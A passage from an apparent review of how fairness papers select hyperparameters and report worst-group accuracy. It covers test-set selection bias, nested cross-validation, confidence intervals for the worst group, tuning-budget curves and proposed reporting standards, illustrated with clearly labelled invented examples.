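The shared rule improved DRO by 2.6 to 4.5 points, and on Adult it moved DRO from below ERM to slightly above it. Reporting only the results from the original procedure would have exaggerated ARL's advantage over DRO. ARL beat DRO under both procedures, but it did not beat ERM on COMPAS.

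Lahoti and colleagues also chose every method's hyperparameters from the same ranges of learning rates and batch sizes, using five-fold cross-validation on 70% of the data, and tested on the remaining 30%. They gave the baselines larger networks to make up for ARL's second model.

Even when results are reported under two selection procedures, both procedures may be unsuitable. On LSAC, DRO was more than 10 points below ERM even when tuned for overall AUC. The researchers suspect noisy labels on COMPAS, but a shortfall as large as the one on LSAC is a reason to check the code and the search range.

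### Scores copied from older papers

Many papers copy their baselines' scores from earlier work to save computing time. If the earlier researchers selected their models on the test set, the copied scores are too high. The best solution is to rerun the old method with validation selection. Reproducing the published score first, with the original selection rule, helps rule out an implementation mistake as the cause of a low result. Downloading the original model and scoring it again on the same test set isn't enough, because the original researchers chose that model for its high score on those examples, which was partly luck.

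If rerunning a baseline takes too much compute, researchers can report a second score for their own method, selected on the test set as in the older paper, and put it in a separate column with the old scores. Seo and colleagues reported both kinds of score for BiasEdit. The comparison in the second column still favors whichever method had more tries, and the number of tries behind an old score is often unknown. Researchers should state these limitations and base their main claim on the validation-selected results.

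Comparing a validation-selected score with a test-selected one is sometimes harmless. If a new method selected on validation data beats a baseline selected on the test set, the bias favored the baseline, so the lead is probably real, provided it is larger than the noise and both methods used the same data and networks. If the new method is slightly behind, the comparison is inconclusive, because the baseline's inflated score may explain the gap. Subtracting a guess at the inflation isn't a good remedy, because the inflation depends on how many settings were tried and how much their scores varied.

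### A worked protocol

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a new method beats ERM at recognising blond hair on CelebA, as measured by worst-group accuracy over the usual four groups. The method has two hyperparameters of its own. Each run takes three hours, compared with two hours for ERM. The results below are invented.

Before any training, the researcher writes down the data split, the pretrained network, the selection rule and the budget. Both methods use the standard split, and the rule is to pick the configuration with the highest worst-group accuracy on validation data, breaking ties by average accuracy. The new method gets 50 random configurations, which take 150 hours. ERM gets 75, which take the same time, and the first 50 of these are used to compare the methods at equal numbers of trials. If the new method trains on group labels, group subsampling should also get a hyperparameter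 search.

During the search, the researcher draws the optimiser, learning rate, weight decay, batch size and stopping point from the same ranges for both methods, and adds the two extra hyperparameters for the new one. The best ERM configuration has the lowest learning rate allowed, so the researcher lowers the limit for both methods and repeats both searches, still without looking at the test set.

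After the search, the researcher retrains each winning configuration with five new seeds and scores those models on the test set. Blond men are the group with the lowest accuracy throughout.

| | ERM, 50 tries | ERM, 75 tries | New method, 50 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best validation score, blond men | 147 of 182 (80.8%) | 149 of 182 (81.9%) | 157 of 182 (86.3%) |
| Average test score of five new models | 78.9% | 79.3% | 83.1% |

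The new method leads by 4.2 points with equal numbers of trials and by 3.8 with equal time, so the choice of budget hardly matters here. The validation scores are higher than the test scores, as expected when settings are selected for their high validation scores.

To judge the lead, the researcher compares the two methods on each of the 180 blond men in the test set. For each man, the researcher takes the share of the five new-method models that classify him correctly and subtracts the share of the five ERM models that do. These differences average 3.8 points. If their standard deviation is 33 points, the standard error is about 2.5 points, and a 95% interval runs from about −1 to 9 points. The interval is slightly too narrow because it leaves out variation across seeds.

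The new method probably helps, but 180 blond men are too few to be sure, and training more models wouldn't change that. The researcher could repeat the whole procedure, including the search, on other datasets or on new splits of CelebA, which has 1,749 blond men in total. If the method is meant for people without group labels, the researcher should also redo the selection using worst-class accuracy. This requires only the saved validation results and five new runs of any configuration that the new rule selects, without a new search.

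## What should a paper do and report so that its result can be trusted?

The researcher in that example scored models on the test set only after choosing a configuration for each method, so the search could not inflate the results. Readers can't tell this from the scores alone, so the paper should report that the search didn't use the test data and give enough detail to judge how precise the final score is.

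### Opening the test set once

The simplest protection is to evaluate on the test set only once. The researcher fixes the groups and the selection rule before training, then publishes the first test result, good or bad.

The main drawback of a separate test set is that it leaves less data for training and validation. If the smallest group has 200 people and 100 of them are in the test set, only 100 remain for training and validation, and the group's final accuracy still has a standard error of about 4 points. The researcher also can't change the method to improve a disappointing test result. Someone who finds a real bug after opening the test set should fix it but report the scores from before and after the fix, because people look harder for bugs when they dislike a result.

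Nothing enforces this rule on most public benchmarks, since anyone can download the test labels. FairPrep, software from Schelter and colleagues that keeps test data from its users, enforces the rule by running their components in a fixed order. It also keeps test data separate during data preparation. Filling in missing incomes with the average income of the whole dataset would leak information about the test set into training, so FairPrep computes such averages from the training data alone.

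Having to follow FairPrep's order of steps is a minor drawback. A bigger one is that every run ends with test scores, so a user can run the whole program 20 times with different search ranges and keep the best result. Only someone else who holds the test labels and limits the number of attempts can prevent that.

But withholding test labels can lead researchers to report results on the validation set instead. This often happens with ImageNet and with GLUE, a collection of language benchmarks, because their official test labels are not public. Fregonara and colleagues note that the developers of RoBERTa, a language model, kept the checkpoint with the highest GLUE validation accuracy and reported its score on the same data. The published code for three image models, DeiT, BEiT and MAE, labels ImageNet's validation data as the "test" set. So a researcher who truthfully writes "we selected on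 the validation set" may have used the same data for the final score.

### Nested cross-validation for small datasets

A dataset of 1,000 people is too small to divide three ways. If 100 of them belong to the worst group, a 20% test set contains only about 20 of those, and the standard error rises to about 9 points. Nested cross-validation uses everyone as a test case once:

1. Split the data into five parts, each with the same mix of groups.
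2. Set one part aside. On the other four, run ordinary cross-validation for every configuration and choose the one with the highest worst-group accuracy.
3. Retrain that configuration on all four parts and score it on the part set aside.
4. Repeat with each of the other parts set aside in turn, running a new search each time.
5. Add up each group's correct answers over the five test parts, then find the group with the lowest accuracy.

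In the last step, it matters whether the lower group score is taken before or after combining the five parts. Suppose two groups of 100 people each have a true accuracy of 80%. Taking the lower score in each part and averaging the five results gives about 75%, because each score comes from only 20 people. Combining the answers from all five parts before taking the lower score gives about 77.7%.

Varma and Simon showed in a simulation how badly ordinary cross-validation can mislead after tuning, and found that nested cross-validation removed most of the bias. Schelter and colleagues followed the same principle in their German Credit experiment, but used repeated random splits instead of rotating folds.

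With 30 configurations and nested cross-validation using five inner and five outer folds, the search takes 750 training runs, plus five to retrain the selected configurations. A single validation split needs only 30. The extra runs take little time for a decision tree, but for a network that takes two hours to train, the full procedure takes about 63 days on one processor. The five searches may also choose different configurations, so the result describes the whole procedure of tuning and training, and a user who wants one model has to run the search again on all the data.

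### Fresh data for a fairness test

Some fairness claims are pass-or-fail, for example that the gap between two groups is below a set limit. A long hyperparameter search makes it easy to pass such a test by luck. *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) deals with this by allowing only one attempt at the test.

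FRG turns each person's record into a set of numbers that other people can use for their own predictions. The user sets the largest acceptable gap between groups in the rate of positive predictions, and the acceptable risk of exceeding it, which was 10% in the main experiments. FRG uses 90% of the training data to find one candidate, then trains a second model on the same data to produce the largest gap it can from the candidate's numbers. It uses the remaining 10% to calculate an upper confidence limit for that gap. If the limit is above the acceptable gap, FRG returns no model. It doesn't try a second candidate on the same data, because every further test is another chance to pass by luck.

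The user may therefore end up without a usable model. In one strict test on the Adult data, with a maximum gap of 3.5 points and a 1% risk, no candidate passed when the search used the same confidence limit as the final test, because the candidates had overfitted the search data. When the researchers multiplied the search limit by 1.75, 90% of candidates passed. At 2.25 or more, all of them passed but predicted no better than chance (AUC 0.50).

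Luo and colleagues are equally careful with hyperparameters. They tune on additional datasets created for that purpose, fix the settings, and then train on 20 other randomly drawn training sets. Tuning on those 20 sets would have biased their estimate of how often the method breaks the limit. Several rival methods met the limit on validation data but often exceeded it on test data, whereas FRG stayed within the 10% risk. However, FRG's guarantee assumes that the second model finds nearly the largest possible gap, which nobody can check directly.

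### A confidence interval for the worst group

Suppose a model correctly classifies 80 of the 100 test examples in its worst group. The textbook 95% interval is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or 72.2% to 87.8%. This formula fails for very accurate models. If all 100 answers are correct, the interval has no width. The Wilson interval is a better choice:

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

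Here $\hat p$ is the measured accuracy, $n$ is the number of examples in the group, and $z$ is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 80 correct answers out of 100, the interval runs from 71.1% to 86.7%.

That calculation is right for a group the researcher named in advance. But the researcher picked the group with the lowest score after seeing every group's results, and a different group may have the lowest true accuracy. The invented results below illustrate this.

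| Group | Correct | Score | 95% interval | Adjusted for four groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 of 100 | 80% | 71.1% to 86.7% | 68.4% to 88.1% |
| B | 17 of 20 | 85% | 64.0% to 94.8% | 57.4% to 96.0% |
| C | 368 of 400 | 92% | 88.9% to 94.3% | 87.9% to 94.8% |
| D | 950 of 1,000 | 95% | 93.5% to 96.2% | 93.0% to 96.5% |

Group A has the lowest measured score, but group B's true score could easily be lower, because its measured score comes from only 20 people. To be about 95% confident in all four intervals at once, the researcher can divide the 5% risk of error equally among them (the Bonferroni correction). Each group then gets a 98.75% interval, with a $z$ of about 2.50.

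If all four intervals contain the true accuracies, the true worst-group accuracy lies between the lowest of the lower limits and the lowest of the upper limits. Here that range is 57.4% to 88.1%, about twice as wide as the unadjusted interval for group A. Luo and colleagues use the same reasoning when an attribute has several values. For five marital statuses, they need 25 intervals, each with 99.6% confidence, to be 90% confident overall.

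The ± figure in many papers is only the standard deviation across training seeds. It leaves out most of the sampling error because all the seeds are evaluated on the same test examples. If the test set has 180 blond men and a model's true accuracy on this group is 80%, its measured accuracy has a standard error of 3.0 points. Averaging five seeds whose errors have a correlation of 0.75 reduces that only to 2.7 points.

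### Proposed reporting standards

Several of the standards described here cover part of the problem, but none specifically requires researchers to say whether they selected a model by worst-group accuracy.

Shrestha and colleagues recommend that researchers working on bias reduction compare several leading methods under fair conditions, use datasets in which they can control the number and strength of the biases, and test for hidden biases as well as labelled ones. They also recommend that researchers report whether they used the test distribution for model selection, and check how methods perform when tuned on other distributions. Because the test distribution is broader than the test set, this last recommendation applies even to researchers who tune on Waterbirds' evenly mixed validation images.

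**Stated selection rules and significance tests.** In *BiasBed*, Kalischek, Daudt and colleagues propose a protocol for research on texture bias, the tendency of image classifiers to recognise objects by surface texture instead of shape. The selection problem is the same as in fairness benchmarks, although texture bias doesn't concern groups of people. The protocol requires several training runs, an explicit rule for choosing the checkpoint, and a significance test across datasets. Their software offers three rules: the epoch with the best test score, the average test score over the last epochs, and the epoch with the best validation score. They call the first rule cherry-picking and include it only to show its effect.

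Over ten runs on drawings that show only the edges of objects, ERM averaged 32.6% when the researchers picked the best epoch on the test set and 22.6% when they picked it on validation data. Another method, InfoDrop, fell from 31.7% to 19.0%. It was within a point of ERM with test-set selection but last of four methods with validation selection. Not all of this difference is optimistic bias, because the validation data were ordinary photographs, which are a poor guide to performance on drawings.

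No method in their main comparison beat ERM by a statistically significant margin. One of them, which trains on images distorted by another network, came very close. It ranked 3.25 places above ERM on average over ten datasets, and the standard formula requires about 3.32. As in the medical and NH-Fair benchmarks, a test based on ranks can easily miss a real improvement when there are few datasets. (Anyone copying the protocol should also know that the printed formula for comparing pairs of methods swaps the number of methods with the number of datasets, although the published p-values fit the correct version.)

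**Performance at each tuning budget.** Card, Schwartz and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, want researchers to report how good a model they could expect after 1, 2, 3 or more tries, instead of only the final winner. If $V_1, \dots, V_n$ are the validation scores of $n$ random configurations, the quantity to plot is

$$\theta_n = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(V_1, \dots, V_n)\big].$$

A paper can plot the best validation score expected after each number of hyperparameter settings tried. The search has already produced the scores needed to estimate this curve, so it requires no extra training. "Show Your Work" (Dodge et al., 2019) includes an experiment on classifying film reviews in which logistic regression was better than a neural network for budgets below ten tries, and the network was better for larger ones. Reporting only the winner after 50 tries would have hidden this. The paper also estimates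 that a random search would need 55 tries, or 18 days on a GPU, to match the published validation score of one question-answering model, whose developers had not reported how they tuned it.

Their estimate of the curve is slightly too low, as Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) proved in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*. Suppose four configurations score 70%, 76%, 80% and 84%, and we want the expected best of two. The original formula gives 80.4%, because it in effect draws two scores with replacement and so sometimes draws the same configuration twice. Averaging the higher score over the six possible pairs gives the unbiased estimate, 81.3%. In a simulation with 25 tries per method, the original estimate put the wrong network ahead for budgets of 20 to 25 tries. Confidence intervals from resampling were also too narrow. With 50 tries and a budget of 20, the nominal 95% intervals contained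 the true value only about 70% of the time.

Budget curves for worst-group accuracy can rise purely by chance. Suppose 30 configurations all have a true accuracy of 80% on blond men, with an error correlation of 0.75. On the 182 blond men in CelebA's validation set, the curve would still rise by about 3 points between the first try and the thirtieth. A researcher with enough data can avoid this by choosing configurations on one validation set and plotting their scores on another. Budget curves also assume random search, so they don't apply to adaptive searches.

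Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2023) borrow multiverse analysis from psychology in *One Model Many Scores*. The researcher lists every reasonable choice in building and evaluating a model, runs all the combinations, and publishes the whole range of results.

They predicted which low-income Americans have public health insurance and measured fairness by race. Their score was the largest difference between any two groups in true-positive or false-positive rate, so 0 is perfectly fair and 1 is the worst possible. Nine design decisions, such as whether to exclude race as an input and where to set the cutoff, gave 61,440 combinations. They evaluated each resulting model in 28 ways, varying how they grouped people, whether they left out small groups, and which part of the population they tested.

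For 94.5% of the models, the fairness score varied by at least 0.9 depending only on how the model was evaluated. One typical model scored 0.638 under the main evaluation and a perfect 0 under another. Very small groups probably explain much of this variation. The smallest racial group made up about 0.01% of the data, and a rate calculated from a handful of people can be 0% or 100% by chance. A researcher could still exploit that noise as easily as a real difference.

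Evaluating one finished model in 28 ways takes little compute because it needs no retraining. Running the full set of designs takes a lot, but a random 1% of the combinations was enough to identify the decisions that mattered most. Simson and colleagues warn against using the results to pick the fairest-looking combination, which would turn the analysis into a very large search on the test set. A paper on worst-group accuracy could apply the idea by reporting the score under each reasonable definition of the groups, such as CelebA's two sexes and its four combinations of sex and hair colour.

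The 2026 paper template for NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, includes a checklist that doesn't count towards the nine-page limit. Recent versions of the checklist ask whether authors report the data splits, the hyperparameters and how they chose them. They also ask for properly defined error bars or other information about statistical significance. Reviewers see the answers, but authors may answer "no" if they explain why.

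An honest and complete answer to the question about how the authors chose the hyperparameters would reveal test-set selection. But neither that question nor the one about error bars mentions groups, so an author can report error bars across seeds without giving any interval for the worst group.

### Is it enough to disclose test-set selection?

Fregonara and colleagues propose that researchers who tune on the test set should say so openly. They accept that disclosure doesn't remove the bias, and write that such tuning "adds a clear bias". Disclosure alone also doesn't tell readers how much the bias inflates the score.

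In the earlier example of 30 equally good configurations with independent errors and a true accuracy of 80%, the best typically gets about 88 of 100 right. The ordinary 95% interval for that score is 80.2% to 93.0%, which narrowly excludes the true accuracy. If the researcher also reports the number of tries, a reader can correct for all 30 with Bonferroni and get 74.3% to 94.9%. That interval accounts for picking the best score but is very wide, and it is valid only if the researcher fixed the list of configurations in advance and counted every checkpoint.

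If a paper selects hyperparameters by test-set worst-group accuracy, disclosing this is much better than omitting it. But an acceptable estimate of worst-group accuracy still requires either a score from hyperparameters selected on validation data, like the one reported for BiasEdit, or a test on new data.

### How much do papers report?

Card and colleagues checked 50 randomly chosen papers with experiments from EMNLP 2018, a conference on language processing, against their own reporting checklist and found that none reported everything on it. This is the best count of what researchers leave out, though it is old and doesn't concern fairness.

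| Information | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Training, validation and test splits | 92% |
| Best hyperparameters | 74% |
| Code | 30% |
| Validation accuracy | 24% |
| Search method | 14% |
| Spread of scores | 10% |
| Number of configurations tried | 10% |
| Range searched for each hyperparameter | 8% |

Most papers gave the winning settings, but only one in ten gave the number of tries, which readers need to judge how much luck contributed to the result. Reporting may have improved since, because these papers appeared before NeurIPS made its checklist compulsory in 2019. The only counts in fairness research are small ones of missing selection rules, by Zong and colleagues and by Lee and colleagues, and nobody seems to have counted how many papers report the number of tries or an interval for the worst group.

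### What to report

The table below lists the minimum a reader needs to judge a published worst-group accuracy. "Synthesis" marks requirements that follow from the evidence but don't appear in this form in any of the proposals above. The number of correct answers in each group takes up almost no space and is especially useful, because readers can use it to recalculate the worst-group accuracy, the gaps between groups and the intervals.

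| Item | What to report | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Group sizes | Number of training, validation and test examples in each group | Card and colleagues for the splits, synthesis for the groups |
| Selection data | Which data influenced the choice, whether they had the same mix of groups as the test set, and whether any also count towards the final score | Shrestha and colleagues, Fregonara and colleagues |
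| Selection rule | The score used to choose the configuration, and whether it required group labels | Card and colleagues for the score, synthesis for the labels |
| Search space | The search method, the range of each hyperparameter and the winning values | Card and colleagues |
| Number of trials | Configurations tried for each method, including abandoned searches | Card and colleagues, synthesis for abandoned searches |
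| Seeds | Number of runs, their mean and standard deviation, and whether the researcher chose among them | Kalischek and colleagues, synthesis for the choice |
| Checkpoint rule | How the researcher decided which epoch's model to score | Kalischek and colleagues |
| All group accuracies | Correct answers and total examples for every group | Synthesis |
| Intervals | An interval for the worst group, adjusted for the number of groups, separate from the variation across seeds | Synthesis, adapting the intervals of Luo and colleagues |
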